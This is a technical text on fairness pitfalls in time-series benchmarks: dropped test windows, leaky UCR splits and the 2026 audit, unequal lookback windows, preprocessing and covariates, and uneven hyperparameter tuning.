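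The windows are in time order, so the program always drops the latest ones. Assuming the trained models stayed the same and only the test batches changed, we can calculate from the table that the average error on the last 113 windows was about 1.40 for PatchTST, 1.21 for DLinear and 0.84 for FEDformer. On the other 2,432 windows, all three average between 0.37 and 0.46. The data near the end of the ETTh2 test period are evidently unusual, and PatchTST has the largest error there, so leaving those windows out improves its score the most.

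According to a notice in the code repository of FITS, a small forecasting network published in 2024, Luke Darlow of the University of Edinburgh found the setting that drops the last incomplete test batch, which dates back to Informer's original code. The notice lists PatchTST, DLinear, Autoformer, FEDformer and FiLM as affected. TimesNet and iTransformer use the same setting but test with a batch size of one, so they lose no windows. A table that copies published results for both PatchTST and iTransformer may therefore compare errors averaged over different test sets.

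According to the notice, the small datasets ETTh1 and ETTh2 suffer most. The larger ETTm2 has 11,185 test windows at the same horizon, and a batch size of 512 loses 433 of them, or 3.9%. To fix the problem, the researcher turns off the setting that drops the last incomplete batch and concatenates the batches instead of stacking them, because stacking requires batches of equal size. Anyone copying an error value from one of the affected papers needs to check whether it predates the fix.

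### The fixed UCR split

Classification datasets mostly come as separate series, so the researcher only has to decide which ones go into the training set. The UCR archive supplies each dataset with a fixed training set and test set. Dau and colleagues explain that the curators wanted others to be able to reproduce results exactly. Under five-fold cross-validation, someone who reimplements a method and gets a slightly lower accuracy cannot tell whether different folds or a bug caused the difference. With a fixed split and a deterministic method, such as nearest neighbour, any difference is a reason to look for a mistake.

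The curators meant the fixed split as a minimum. They also recommend repeated resampling, but not for every dataset. For example, EthanolLevel contains spectra of spirits in 20 types of bottle, and the task is to recognise the alcohol level. No bottle type occurs in both the training and test sets, so a classifier cannot succeed by recognising the bottle. Pooling and reshuffling the series would undo this separation.

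A fixed split is useful only if everyone has the same one. In the 2015 version of the UCR archive, the curators accidentally swapped the training and test sets of fourteen datasets, including FordA, Earthquakes and Strawberry, and they swapped them back in 2018. For these datasets, accuracies from papers that used the 2015 files are not comparable with new runs on the corrected files, even though the dataset names are the same.

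### Splitting by subject

When one person contributes several series, a random split will usually put some of them in the training set and some in the test set. A classifier can then do well by recognising the person's habits or body. Splitting by subject prevents this by assigning all of a person's series to the same set. This requires a label on each series that identifies the person. The same idea applies to series grouped by animal, machine, patient or recording session.

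*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) notes that whether subjects shared between the training and test sets count as leakage depends on what the classifier is for. The UCR archive has two datasets made from the same smartwatch recordings of four people, who each performed six gestures in two sessions. GesturePebbleZ1 uses everyone's first session for training and everyone's second for testing, which suits a watch that its owner has trained. GesturePebbleZ2 uses two people for training and the other two for testing, which suits a watch that has to work for strangers. Dau and colleagues expected GesturePebbleZ2 to be harder, and their baseline results confirmed it.

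The effect of random splitting varies in size between datasets. Pebrianto (2026), in *A Group-Aware Comparative Study of Classical Machine Learning and Deep Learning Methods*, compared random and subject-based splits on two sets of smartphone motion data, refitting the scaling on each training fold. The measure was macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and weights every class equally. For a network with convolutional and LSTM layers, random splitting raised macro-F1 by 0.033 on UCI-HAR (30 people) and by 0.093 on KU-HAR (89 people).

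Overlap cannot explain the KU-HAR result, because Pebrianto used non-overlapping windows for that dataset. The effect is also large compared with the differences between models. Under the subject-based split, LightGBM, a decision-tree method, beat the best network on KU-HAR by 0.029. Using a random split for the network alone could easily have reversed that ranking.

Platte and colleagues found much larger drops. In one mine, their best precision was 0.997 under a random split, 0.954 on a phone not in the training data and 0.694 on a person not in the training data. In a second mine, the figures were 0.999, 0.826 and 0.611.

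As in forecasting, overlapping windows make a test set look larger than it is, and *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests* (2026) points out that holding out subjects does not fix this. If thousands of test windows all come from three volunteers, they may still provide very little evidence about people in general.

### The 2026 audit of the UCR archive

In November 2026, Swelam, Küken and colleagues published *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, an audit of all 128 UCR datasets. They traced each dataset to its source and asked whether the test set is independent of the training set. AI agents drafted and cross-checked the records, and the researchers decided the disputed cases.

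| Verdict | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Test set depends on the training set: duplicated series | 17 |
| Test set depends on the training set: wrongly shared sources only | 24 |
| Too little information to check | 65 |
| Different days or windows of one continuing process | 7 |
| Artificially generated series, not assessed by source | 8 |
| Sources kept apart | 7 |

Forty-one datasets have a dependent test set, and only seven have a split that clearly keeps the sources apart. The 65 uncertain cases may have sound splits, but many lack the identifiers needed to check. For instance, several datasets of finger-bone outlines come from X-rays, but nothing in them shows whether the same patient appears in both the training and test sets.

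The audit counted series as duplicates only if all their stored values matched exactly, so it would miss a copy with even a small rounding difference. It then tested MiniRocket, a fast classifier built on a large set of convolutional filters, separately on the duplicated test series and on the rest.

| Dataset | Duplicated test series | Accuracy on duplicates | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
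| PowerCons | 67 of 180 | 1.000 | 0.991 |
| Crop | 2,753 of 16,800 | 0.992 | 0.722 |
| Worms | 10 of 77 | 1.000 | 0.701 |
| InlineSkate | 6 of 550 | 1.000 | 0.471 |
| ElectricDevices | 208 of 7,711 | 0.365 | 0.752 |

PowerCons has the largest share of duplicates, but including them hardly changes MiniRocket's accuracy because it classifies nearly all the other series correctly. Including duplicates raises its accuracy from 0.722 to 0.766 on Crop and from 0.701 to 0.740 on Worms. It lowers accuracy on ElectricDevices, where some identical series have conflicting labels and no classifier can get all of them right.

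The duplicated series might just be easy to classify, so Swelam and colleagues also compared MiniRocket's accuracy with and without the duplicates in the training set. Removing them lowered accuracy on several datasets, so at least part of the advantage comes from training on series that are also in the test set. Still, the problem is smaller than the count of 17 datasets suggests. In nine of them, duplicates make up less than 1% of the test set, and in FaceAll only one series out of 1,690 is affected.

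The 24 datasets with wrongly shared sources are harder to judge because the right split depends on the task. If the task is to recognise a gesture or a disease, the test set needs new people. If the task is to identify a person, the test set needs new recordings of the same people. SemgHandMovementCh2 does not meet the first requirement because its training and test sets contain muscle signals from the same five people. SemgHandSubjectCh2 does not meet the second. Its task is to tell those five people apart, but each was recorded in only one session, so a classifier may be recognising where the electrodes were placed that day.

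Wafer, a dataset from semiconductor production, may be the clearest case. Each wafer has six sensor traces, which the archive treats as separate series. The audit matched these series to the raw files and found 690 wafers with traces in both the training and test sets. Every training series has another trace of the same wafer in the test set. Dau and colleagues list Wafer among the twelve datasets they consider solved, because at least one method reaches 100% accuracy. The shared wafers may not be the reason for that score, but they make it weak evidence of accuracy on new wafers.

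The audit also found no real prediction problem behind the labels in 52 of the 128 datasets. Its title refers to PigAirwayPressure, whose recordings come from a study of how to detect internal bleeding, but the task in the archive is to identify which of 52 pigs a recording came from.

### When a shared flaw changes the ranking

One might think that a flawed split does no harm to a comparison as long as every model has the same one. Let a₁ and a₂ be two models' accuracies on properly separated data, and b₁ and b₂ what each gains from the flaw. Then:

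observed difference = (a₁ − a₂) + (b₁ − b₂)

The flaw cancels out of the comparison only if both models gain equally from it. Otherwise, it favours the model that gains more, even though the test conditions were formally the same.

When a test series exactly duplicates a training series, a nearest-neighbour classifier finds the match at distance zero, under either Euclidean distance or dynamic time warping, and returns its label. A heavily regularised network fits individual series less closely and may get some duplicates wrong. If two methods do equally well on the new series in Worms, but one gets all ten duplicates right and the other gets seven, the first leads by 3 of 77 series, or 3.9 percentage points. Duplicates in the UCR archive may therefore favour the standard nearest-neighbour baseline over some proposed networks.

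Roth measured how much different models gain from leakage on tabular data by copying test rows into the training set. With 10% duplicates, the average gain divided by its standard deviation across datasets was 0.37 for naive Bayes, a very simple classifier, and 1.11 for a decision tree, which can memorise individual rows. Logistic regression, two tree ensembles and nearest neighbour fell in between. A large neural network trained for many epochs would probably gain more than a small one, but these experiments did not include neural networks.

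Having the same people or devices in the training and test sets can reverse a result. When Platte and colleagues added the phone's orientation to the magnetic readings in the second mine, precision rose by a median of 0.010 under a random split but fell by 0.202 on phones absent from training. Testing with only the random split would have favored the worse input. *EEG-Based Classification of Hypnotic Susceptibility Using Two-Dimensional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026) reports a similar reversal between brain regions. The region at the back of the head had the highest accuracy under a random split, 0.72, but its accuracy fell to 0.45 when the test person was absent from training, which is no better than guessing between the two classes.

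But a stricter split often changes little. *fNIRSAtlas* (2026) compares ten classifiers on recordings of blood oxygen in the brain. Its main results come from shuffling each person's trials before splitting them, so test trials can be close in time to training trials. Splitting each person's trials into consecutive blocks instead lowered accuracy by about one percentage point and changed the ranking only by swapping the sixth and seventh models. Both splits train and test on the same person, so this does not show how the models would rank on new people.

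A researcher can check whether duplicates affect the ranking without retraining any model, by removing the duplicated test series and recomputing each model's accuracy from its saved predictions. Checking the effect of shared subjects requires new splits and new training runs. This is possible for datasets with subject identifiers, such as UCI-HAR, but not for most of the 65 uncertain UCR datasets unless someone recovers the missing information from the original sources.

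## Input length, preprocessing and extra inputs

Two models trained on the same period and tested on the same windows can still receive different information. One may use four days of history and the other two weeks. One may have the hour of the day as an input, or a few parameters for each series, while the other has neither. Many of these differences change the error by more than the gap between neighbouring columns of a results table, although papers often treat them as implementation details.

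### Why 96 steps handicaps a linear model

The usual lookback window of 96 steps covers four days of hourly data, one day of ETTm1 and only 16 hours of Weather, which is recorded every ten minutes. In hourly road traffic data, the same hour of the previous week lies 168 steps back, outside this window. A linear model therefore has to predict Saturday's traffic from Tuesday to Friday, without any weekend data. A window of 336 hours contains every day of the week twice.

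*Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* gave its linear models 336 input steps and the Transformers 96. Its stated reason is that linear models underfit short inputs, while Transformers tend to overfit long ones. It also tested 12 input lengths from 24 to 720 steps on the Traffic and Electricity datasets. As the input grew longer, the linear models' errors fell a lot, while the Transformers' errors stayed level or rose.

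Moretti and colleagues later ran DLinear with 96 input steps, which roughly indicates how much of its lead came from the input window. The table shows MSEs at horizon 96.

| Dataset | FEDformer, 96 steps | DLinear, 336 steps | DLinear, 96 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.193 | 0.140 | 0.195 |
| Traffic | 0.587 | 0.410 | 0.648 |
| Weather | 0.217 | 0.176 | 0.196 |

With 96 input steps, DLinear only ties with FEDformer on Electricity, loses to it on Traffic and keeps about half of its lead on Weather. The last column comes from a different program, but the differences on Electricity and Traffic are too large for that to be the main cause. So the well-known result that a linear layer beats the Transformers of 2022 depends partly on giving the linear layer two weeks of input, and a later paper that sets every model to 96 steps tests a much weaker DLinear.

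A longer window also gives DLinear more weights. It has 2·L·H weights for a lookback L and a horizon H, so going from 96 to 336 steps at horizon 96 raises the number from 18,432 to 64,512. More weights and older data can both reduce accuracy. On Exchange at horizon 720, a plain linear layer had an MSE of 0.763 with 96 steps and 0.964 with 336. *GatedLinear* (2026) varied the window of its own model and found that accuracy improved with longer windows on Traffic and Weather, fell with very long ones on ETTm1 and Exchange, and was at or near its best at moderate lengths on ETTh1, ETTm2 and Electricity.

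More elaborate networks can also gain a lot from a longer input window. In *TA-SparseMG* (2026), lengthening only the proposed model's window from 96 to 720 steps lowered its average MSE on six datasets from 0.354 to 0.287. In *A Unified Frequency Domain Decomposition Framework* (2025), going from 96 to 384 steps lowered the model's average MSE on ETTh1 from 0.439 to 0.414. A paper that used a long window for its own model and 96 steps for the baselines could report gains of this size without a better architecture.

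### Tuning the window for every model

Abdelmalak, Madhusudhanan and colleagues (2025), in *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets*, treated the input window as a hyperparameter of each model. They compared six architectures on seven standard datasets at four horizons. For each combination of model, dataset and horizon, they ran an automated search over 20 configurations, which varied the window (96, 192, 336, 512 or 720 steps) and settings such as the learning rate, width and depth. They kept the configuration with the lowest validation MSE. They averaged the final errors over five seeds and included the incomplete last batch in the test runs.

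Most of the architectures were built in two versions. The channel-independent version forecasts each series from its own past alone, and the channel-dependent version also uses the other series. The original PatchTST and DLinear are channel-independent, and the original iTransformer is channel-dependent.

With 96 input steps, iTransformer is much more accurate than DLinear. In the runs by Moretti and colleagues, its MSE on Electricity at horizon 96 is 0.154, while DLinear's is 0.193. When the input length is tuned, both reach 0.135 in the runs by Abdelmalak and colleagues. Across all seven datasets in those tuned runs, DLinear's average rank among the ten model versions is 5.43 and iTransformer's is 5.86. PatchTST ranks first at 2.14, followed at 2.71 by the channel-independent version of TSMixer, a network of small fully connected layers. On Weather at horizon 96, the channel-dependent Crossformer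 beats the channel-dependent TimeMixer with 96 input steps but loses to it with 336.

The channel-independent models usually did best with inputs of 336 or 720 steps, and with 96 in only 11% of cases. The channel-dependent models did best with 96 or 192 steps in 55% of cases. Abdelmalak and colleagues suggest that information from the other series makes up for a shorter history. If so, a fixed window of 96 steps favours models that combine series, and a researcher could mistake this for a benefit of combining them.

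A Granger causality test, which measures whether the past of one series improves a linear forecast of another, gives the explanation some support. On the standard datasets, the share of pairs with a significant effect fell from 61% when the test used 30 past steps to 27% when it used 192. But the test had only 1,000 time steps, and estimating more coefficients from the same data makes real effects harder to detect.

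The exact ranks are less reliable than the general pattern. Some models ran out of memory on Electricity and Traffic, so Abdelmalak and colleagues copied those models' forecast errors from the TimeMixer paper. The same four Traffic errors appear under both PatchTST and TimeMixer, which is probably a copying mistake. Some averages also disagree with the errors for the individual horizons. For example, iTransformer's average error on Electricity is given as 0.220, but its errors for the four horizons average 0.164.

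Recomputing the ranks from the individual horizons, without Traffic, puts PatchTST and TSMixer both at about 2.6 and moves the channel-independent TimeMixer from 5.29 to 3.2. DLinear and iTransformer rank 5.3 and 5.7, and each beats the other on three of the six datasets. The tuned comparison therefore does not show that DLinear is better than iTransformer, but the gap between them is much smaller than at 96 steps.

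### The case for a fixed length

*PHAT* (2026), which proposes a forecasting network, tunes the window for each model in its main results. It also acknowledges the case for a fixed length, which avoids the worry that some models use more history than others. A fixed length also takes less compute, makes new results easier to compare with published ones, and prevents researchers from searching over windows for their own model only. For example, according to an earlier version of the paper by Abdelmalak and colleagues, the IRPA paper tried windows of 480, 1,920 and 3,600 steps for its own method but left all baselines at 96.

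Models with different lookback windows still have the same history available, because a forecaster could use the whole recording up to the current hour. The window only determines how much of that history a model reads. Giving every model the same window length is not neutral either, because someone has to choose the length, and 96 steps suits iTransformer much better than DLinear.

*PHAT* reports results for both a fixed and a searched input window, and states that its model still performs best with the fixed one. This holds on ETTh1 with 96 steps in and 96 out, where its MSE is 0.375 against 0.378 for the next best model. On ILI, with 24 weeks in and 36 out, TimeMixer is slightly ahead, with an MSE of 2.015 against 2.062. THUML's *Time Series Library* (2023), a widely used collection of forecasting code, also covers both settings, with separate model rankings for a 96-step window and a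 searched window.

Tuning the window seems clearly right when choosing a forecasting method, unless the user will only ever have a short history. A common window is reasonable when testing a component, but the researcher should repeat the test at several lengths, since a component may help at 96 steps only because it makes up for the missing history. Longer windows need more memory and leave slightly fewer training examples. At horizon 96, the ETTh1 training period yields 8,449 windows with a lookback of 96 and 7,825 with a lookback of 720.

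### Normalisation and differencing

Scaling by the training mean and standard deviation does not remove changes over time. If the level is much higher in the test period than in the training period, the network receives inputs unlike any it was trained on. Reversible instance normalisation (RevIN), which is part of PatchTST, deals with this by rescaling each lookback window separately and undoing the rescaling at the end:

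x̃ᵢ = γ · (xᵢ − μ) / √(s² + ε) + β

ŷ = √(s² + ε) · (ỹ − β) / γ + μ

Here μ and s² are the mean and variance of a single lookback window, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, ỹ is the network's output, and γ and β are learned numbers, usually one pair for each series. If γ = 1, β = 0 and the network outputs 0.5, the forecast is 22 for a window with mean 20 and standard deviation 4, and 31 for a later window with mean 30 and standard deviation 2. The network has to learn only the shape of the series, because the window supplies the level and the spread.

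NLinear uses a simpler version. It subtracts the last value of the window, applies a linear layer and adds the value back:

ŷ = W(x − x_L) + x_L

*Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* tested linear layers with and without this subtraction, using an input length of 336 for both. On ETTh2 at horizon 720, the plain layer had an MSE of 0.698, NLinear 0.394 and FEDformer 0.463, so the linear layer beat FEDformer only with the subtraction. On Exchange, the subtraction raised the error from 0.964 to 1.033.

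Differencing replaces each value with its change from the previous one. The forecast then adds the predicted changes to the last observed value:

w(t) = x(t) − x(t−1)

x̂(t+h) = x(t) + ŵ(t+1) + … + ŵ(t+h)

Seasonal differencing replaces each value with its change from one cycle earlier, w(t) = x(t) − x(t−m), where m is the cycle length. A model that predicts zero for every change gives the persistence forecast with ordinary differencing and the seasonal naive forecast with seasonal differencing, so a network trained on differences only has to improve on a sensible baseline. However, errors in the predicted changes add up. With ordinary differencing, if the network overestimates every change by 0.1, its forecast 48 steps ahead is 4.8 too high.

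### How much preprocessing changes the results

Galindo Padilha, de Mattos Neto and Cruz (2026), in *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?*, argue that benchmarks favour models with built-in preprocessing. They tested 11 models on about 29,000 series from the M4 forecasting competition, more than four fifths of them quarterly. They ran each model with 16 preprocessing pipelines, one for each on–off combination of four steps: a Box–Cox transformation (a power or logarithm that compresses large values), seasonal differencing, ordinary differencing and standard scaling. They kept the models' other settings fixed. Their main metric is the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides a forecast's mean absolute error by the average error of a naive forecast on the training data.

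Choosing the best pipeline for each series improved MASE by 27% on average for exponential smoothing, the smallest gain, and by 87% for Informer, the largest. But Galindo Padilha and colleagues made this choice using the test errors. They call it an "oracle" and note that every model improves "by definition", which would not be true if they had chosen pipelines on validation data. Their published results contain errors only for the test horizon.

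The gains are therefore an upper limit on what a forecaster could achieve by choosing among these pipelines. Part of each gain is luck, because the lowest of 16 errors would be below average even if all the pipelines were equally good. If their errors on a series differed only by chance, independently, with a standard deviation of 20% of the average error, the lowest would be about 35% below average (1.77 × 20%). Errors from different pipelines on one series are correlated, so the real effect may be smaller. But a quarterly test horizon has only eight values, so chance can still have a large effect.

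The gains from using one pipeline for all series are more credible. That pipeline was also chosen using test errors, but it was a single choice for about 29,000 series. The table shows average MASE.

| Model | No preprocessing | Scaling only | Best single pipeline | Best pipeline for each series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 2.25 | 2.18 | 2.18 | 1.44 |
| PatchTST | 2.77 | 2.66 | 2.48 | 1.31 |
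| Linear regression | 2.87 | 2.87 | 2.27 | 1.48 |
| Fully connected network | 31.88 | 4.86 | 2.21 | 1.13 |
| Informer | 106.75 | 5.51 | 2.25 | 1.14 |

The first column exaggerates the effect for the last two models. Few researchers would train a neural network on unscaled series of very different sizes, so scaling alone is a better starting point. Adding ordinary differencing to scaling lowers Informer's MASE by 59%, from 5.51 to 2.25. PatchTST improves by only 7% from scaling alone to its best pipeline, and adding differencing to scaling raises its MASE to 3.04.

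These results support the main argument of Galindo Padilha and colleagues. Informer looks twice as bad as PatchTST when the benchmark only scales the data, but it comes out ahead when each model uses its best single pipeline. This new order is fragile, however, because it reversed when they trained a separate model on each series, where PatchTST's best result was 2.26 and Informer's was 2.35. The window for quarterly series was also only four steps, which hardly suits PatchTST because it works by cutting its input into segments.

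No single preprocessing pipeline was fair to every model. Box–Cox combined with both kinds of differencing raised linear regression's average MASE above 10³⁷, because undoing the Box–Cox transformation magnifies errors exponentially. Researchers can choose preprocessing for each series by comparing validation error on the end of its training data.

### Calendar covariates

The hour of the day and the day of the week are known in advance, so a model can take them as inputs for future time steps as well as past ones. Researchers often encode them with sines and cosines. Hour k, for example, becomes the pair sin(2πk/24) and cos(2πk/24), which places 23:00 close to midnight.

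The original code for iTransformer uses calendar covariates, while the original code for PatchTST, DLinear and Crossformer does not. Moretti and colleagues ran all four models with and without these covariates, with the lookback and horizon both set to 96 and other settings fixed. The table shows the MSE without covariates and then with them. The Solar dataset contains the output of 137 solar power plants.

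| Model | Electricity | Weather | Traffic | Solar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | 0.134 → 0.128 | 0.180 → 0.174 | 0.383 → 0.355 | 0.225 → 0.196 |
| iTransformer | 0.167 → 0.154 | 0.176 → 0.170 | 0.444 → 0.409 | 0.221 → 0.197 |
| DLinear | 0.195 → 0.193 | 0.196 → 0.199 | 0.648 → 0.609 | 0.285 → 0.246 |
| Crossformer | 0.141 → 0.139 | 0.154 → 0.154 | 0.540 → 0.548 | 0.177 → 0.176 |

As originally written, iTransformer uses covariates and PatchTST does not. On Solar, comparing them this way would give iTransformer a lead of 0.028 (0.197 against 0.225), but PatchTST reaches 0.196 with the same covariates, which eliminates the lead. On Traffic, the mismatch understates PatchTST's lead, which is 0.026 when only iTransformer has covariates and 0.054 when both models have them.

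Crossformer gains almost nothing from the covariates, so giving every model the same ones does not help them all equally. How a model receives them also matters. DLinear has no natural place for a sequence of covariates, so it got only the calendar values of the last step in the window. Moretti and colleagues checked that their method of adding covariates to each model worked reasonably well compared with the alternatives. A researcher who adds inputs to someone else's baseline should run the same check, because adding them badly can make the baseline worse.

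Removing covariates from a model designed for them can be just as unfair. In *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, removing the time information from Autoformer raised its MSE on Traffic at horizon 336 from 0.676 to 0.908.

Other covariates need more care than calendar features. Tomorrow's measured temperature would help predict tomorrow's electricity use, but it is not available today. Only a weather forecast issued before the forecasting time is a legitimate input, and every model in the comparison should have access to it.

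### Shared and series-specific parameters

A network that forecasts many series can use the same parameters for all of them, separate parameters for each, or a mixture. Moretti and colleagues call these global, local and hybrid models. For series i with lookback window xⁱ:

global: ŷⁱ = F(xⁱ; θ)

local: ŷⁱ = F(xⁱ; θⁱ)

hybrid: ŷⁱ = F(xⁱ; θ, φⁱ)

In a hybrid model, φⁱ is often a short list of learned numbers that the network receives along with the window. These numbers let the network produce different outputs for two customers whose last four days look alike.

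Papers do not always mention series-specific parameters. Moretti and colleagues found some in TimeMixer's normalisation step by reading the code. They removed these parameters from TimeMixer and Crossformer and added them to iTransformer. The table shows the MSE at horizon 96, first with shared parameters only and then with series-specific ones as well.

| Model | Electricity | Weather | Traffic | Solar |
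|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeMixer | 0.180 → 0.151 | 0.178 → 0.164 | 0.463 → 0.464 | 0.367 → 0.366 |
| Crossformer | 0.146 → 0.141 | 0.164 → 0.154 | 0.512 → 0.540 | 0.166 → 0.177 |
| iTransformer | 0.154 → 0.139 | 0.170 → 0.154 | 0.409 → 0.435 | 0.197 → 0.189 |

All three models improve on Weather, where the series are different physical quantities such as temperature and humidity. None improves on Traffic, and two get clearly worse. The 862 series in Traffic all come from the same kind of sensor, so extra parameters for each series may mostly fit noise.

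The effect on DLinear is even larger. With one set of weights for all 21 Weather series, its MSE is 0.196, compared with 0.180 for PatchTST and 0.176 for iTransformer, all without covariates. With separate weights for each series, DLinear's MSE is 0.161. The choice between them is a setting in DLinear's code, and a paper that doesn't say which version it ran omits a detail that can change the ranking.

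Separate weights also increase the model's size, in this case from 18,432 weights to 387,072. A model with series-specific parameters cannot forecast a new series until someone has trained parameters for it. If the proposed model is meant to work on unseen series, a baseline with such parameters has an advantage on the benchmark that it would not have in practice.

### What to equalise

Generally, every method should have access to the same information, and how freely each may use it should depend on the question the comparison is meant to answer.

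| Condition | Testing one component | Comparing whole methods |
|---|---|---|
| Lookback window | Same for all, repeated at several lengths | Best length for each on validation data |
| Normalisation and differencing | Same steps around every network | Best steps for each on validation data |
| Covariates | Same for all | Same ones on offer to all |
| Series-specific parameters | Same arrangement for all | Open to all, unless the task includes new series |
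| Test windows and units of the error | Same for all | Same for all |

The paper has to report the input length, preprocessing and extra inputs for every model, including the baselines. Moretti and colleagues propose a standard form for this, with entries for the window, scaling, covariates and parameters specific to each series.

They also compared the models under matched conditions, giving all of them covariates and series-specific parameters, setting the lookback to 336 and tuning each model. On Electricity at horizon 96, PatchTST had an MSE of 0.125, TimeMixer and a plain fully connected network both had 0.129, and DLinear had 0.140. PatchTST's lead over DLinear was therefore 0.015, compared with 0.065 when the lookback was 96 and the settings were fixed.

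Normalisation built into an architecture is the hardest case. PatchTST's code includes RevIN, so one can argue that RevIN is part of PatchTST and that a baseline without it is a different method. This is right when the question is which method to use, and the baseline should then get the preprocessing a competent user would choose for it.

It is wrong when the paper credits PatchTST's attention or its segments. Galindo Padilha and colleagues write a model with built-in preprocessing as

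ŷ = p⁻¹(F(p(s)))

where s is the input, p the preprocessing and F the forecasting network. RevIN is such a p, and it can be wrapped around a linear layer or an LSTM as easily as around a Transformer. To test F, the researcher should put the same p around both networks. Running both networks with and without it takes only two more runs, and also shows whether one of them depends on it more than the other.

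Some built-in steps are harder to separate from the method. ARIMA chooses how many times to difference a series during fitting, and TimeMixer's normalisation contains the series-specific parameters, so a baseline that used it would also gain those parameters. In such cases the researcher can compare only whole methods, and should not credit the gain to the rest of the architecture. If the new component is itself a normalisation, the researcher should compare it with RevIN in the same network, because beating a network with no normalisation would show only that some normalisation helps.

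## Hyperparameter search and unequal tuning

Two equally good networks can have different errors, even with the same data, inputs and test windows, because a researcher tried more configurations of one than of the other.

### The best of 20 configurations

Suppose a network's MSE varies between configurations like draws from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. The lowest of n draws exceeds x only if all n of them do:

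P(lowest > x) = [1 − F((x − m)/s)]ⁿ

where F is the cumulative normal distribution. The average of the lowest draw is then

E(lowest) = m − cₙ · s

where cₙ depends only on n. The table shows the result for m = 0.42 and s = 0.01.

| Configurations tried | cₙ | Expected lowest MSE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.420 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.408 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.401 |
| 40 | 2.16 | 0.398 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.395 |

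If a researcher tries 20 configurations of the proposed model and one of an equally good baseline, the proposed model comes out ahead by 0.019, or 4.4%. The first few trials matter most, and a baseline with 20 trials is only 0.006 behind a model with 100 trials.

Real errors are not normally distributed. Some configurations fail to train, which raises the mean and the spread without improving the good ones. A published default is also usually better than a random draw, so the gap may be smaller than the formula implies. But s = 0.01 is not an extreme assumption, since changing iTransformer's settings in the *MSAR* experiments lowered its MSE on ETTh1 by 0.050.

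### Better settings, lucky scores and test data

The 0.019 may come from better settings or from luck. Let a configuration's validation error be v = u + e, where u is its error on an unlimited supply of new data and e is chance. If these parts are independent and have standard deviations s_u and s_e across configurations, then s² = s_u² + s_e². The configuration with the lowest validation error has an expected error on new data of

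E(u) = m − cₙ · s_u² / s

If chance plays no part, the whole 0.019 gain is real, and anyone who uses the tuned network will get better forecasts. But crediting the architecture would be a mistake, because the baseline would have gained as much from its own 20 trials.

If the settings make no difference, the best validation error is still 0.019 below the mean, but that configuration's test error is on average no better than any other's. If half the variance is due to chance, the search lowers the test error by 0.009. Luck on the validation set therefore makes the search less useful, but it does not bias the reported test errors downward.

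Choosing the configuration by its test error instead puts the full 0.019 in the table, even if all of it is luck. Choosing the baseline's configuration the same way would make the comparison more even, but neither column would then show how well the models do on new data.

In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) measured how often lucky validation scores cause a search to pick a worse configuration. They reanalysed searches from seven earlier studies, mostly on tabular data. A search overtunes if its final configuration has a higher test error than an earlier leader, meaning a configuration that had the best validation score at the time. Relative overtuning is the gap between the final test error and the lowest test error of any leader, divided by the largest improvement in test error over the first configuration. If the leader's test error starts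 at 0.420, falls to 0.400 and ends at 0.405, the relative overtuning is 0.005/0.020, or 0.25. A value above 1 means that the final configuration is worse than the first.

Excluding searches that barely improved on the first configuration, about 60% of searches had no overtuning and about 10% had an overtuning value above 1. One study had almost no overtuning, while in two others it affected more than half the searches. Schneider and colleagues consider small datasets especially vulnerable.

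Some forecasting benchmarks have very little validation data. The validation period of ILI is 97 weeks, so at a horizon of 60 weeks it has room for only one target without overlap. A researcher who picks the best of 20 configurations there is mostly picking the one that happened to suit those 60 weeks. Choosing settings by training error is even less reliable, and *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) calls this a more extreme and direct form of overtuning.

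It is less clear how much damage repeated use of a test set does. Schneider and colleagues cite a study of Kaggle prediction competitions that found little evidence of substantial overfitting, even though competitors had checked their models against the public test set many times. This finding may not carry over to test sets as small as the 193 weeks of ILI.

### How tuning goes unreported

The simplest form of hidden tuning is to choose the proposed model's learning rate separately for each dataset while leaving the baselines at one value. Trying even four learning rates per dataset gives the proposed model an expected advantage of about one standard deviation, or 0.010 in the example above.

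*STeP-TS* (2026), which proposes a forecasting network, lists its search ranges: learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.005, one to three forecasting heads and input lengths from 520 to 720 steps. Most other settings are fixed, except on Traffic, where the network trains for 70 epochs instead of 30, with a different loss function and much shorter filters. These exceptions were probably made after poor results on Traffic. That is normal practice, but the baselines should then get the same attention on Traffic. Readers can ask whether they did only because the paper lists the exceptions.

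A new network can also inherit tuning from borrowed code. Researchers who build on an existing network often keep its configuration files. If the earlier developers chose the hyperparameters in those files by comparing test errors on ETTh1, the new network benefits from that tuning, even if its own developer never tuned on the test set. A plain LSTM written for the comparison doesn't get this benefit.

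Baselines often run with default settings that suited other data. The best measurements of this come from image classification. *Tune It or Don't Use It* (Brigato, Barz and colleagues, 2021) compared eight methods designed for small training sets with a standard network trained on the usual loss function. It used six datasets, most with about 50 training images per class. For each method and dataset, it searched over learning rate, weight decay (a penalty on large weights), batch size and any method-specific settings, using 100 or 250 trials, and then trained the chosen configuration ten times.

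On a dataset of 500 small photographs, the standard network reached about 46% accuracy with typical default settings and about 58% after tuning. The defaults came from work on large datasets. The networks needed much stronger regularisation on the six small datasets, where the best weight decay was between 4 and 180 times the usual 0.0001.

The published baselines were evidently under-tuned. Two earlier papers reported 46.5% and 52.2% for the same architecture on nearly the same data, and a third reported 26.4% on a small subset of ImageNet, where Brigato and colleagues got 45.0%. The proposed methods, however, did about as well in the new runs as in their own papers, and one did somewhat better. Deep Hybrid Networks, for example, originally led its baseline by about 8 percentage points but trailed it by 4 after both were tuned.

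Across all six datasets, the tuned baseline averaged 67.9%. Only one of the eight specialised methods did better, at 68.7%, and the next best reached 64.9%. The training images and some details differed from those in the original papers, so the comparison with published figures is not exact, but differences of 6 to 18 points are too large for that alone to explain. The study used photographs rather than time series, but it is still relevant because many UCR training sets have even fewer than 500 examples, and their baselines also tend to use settings taken from elsewhere.

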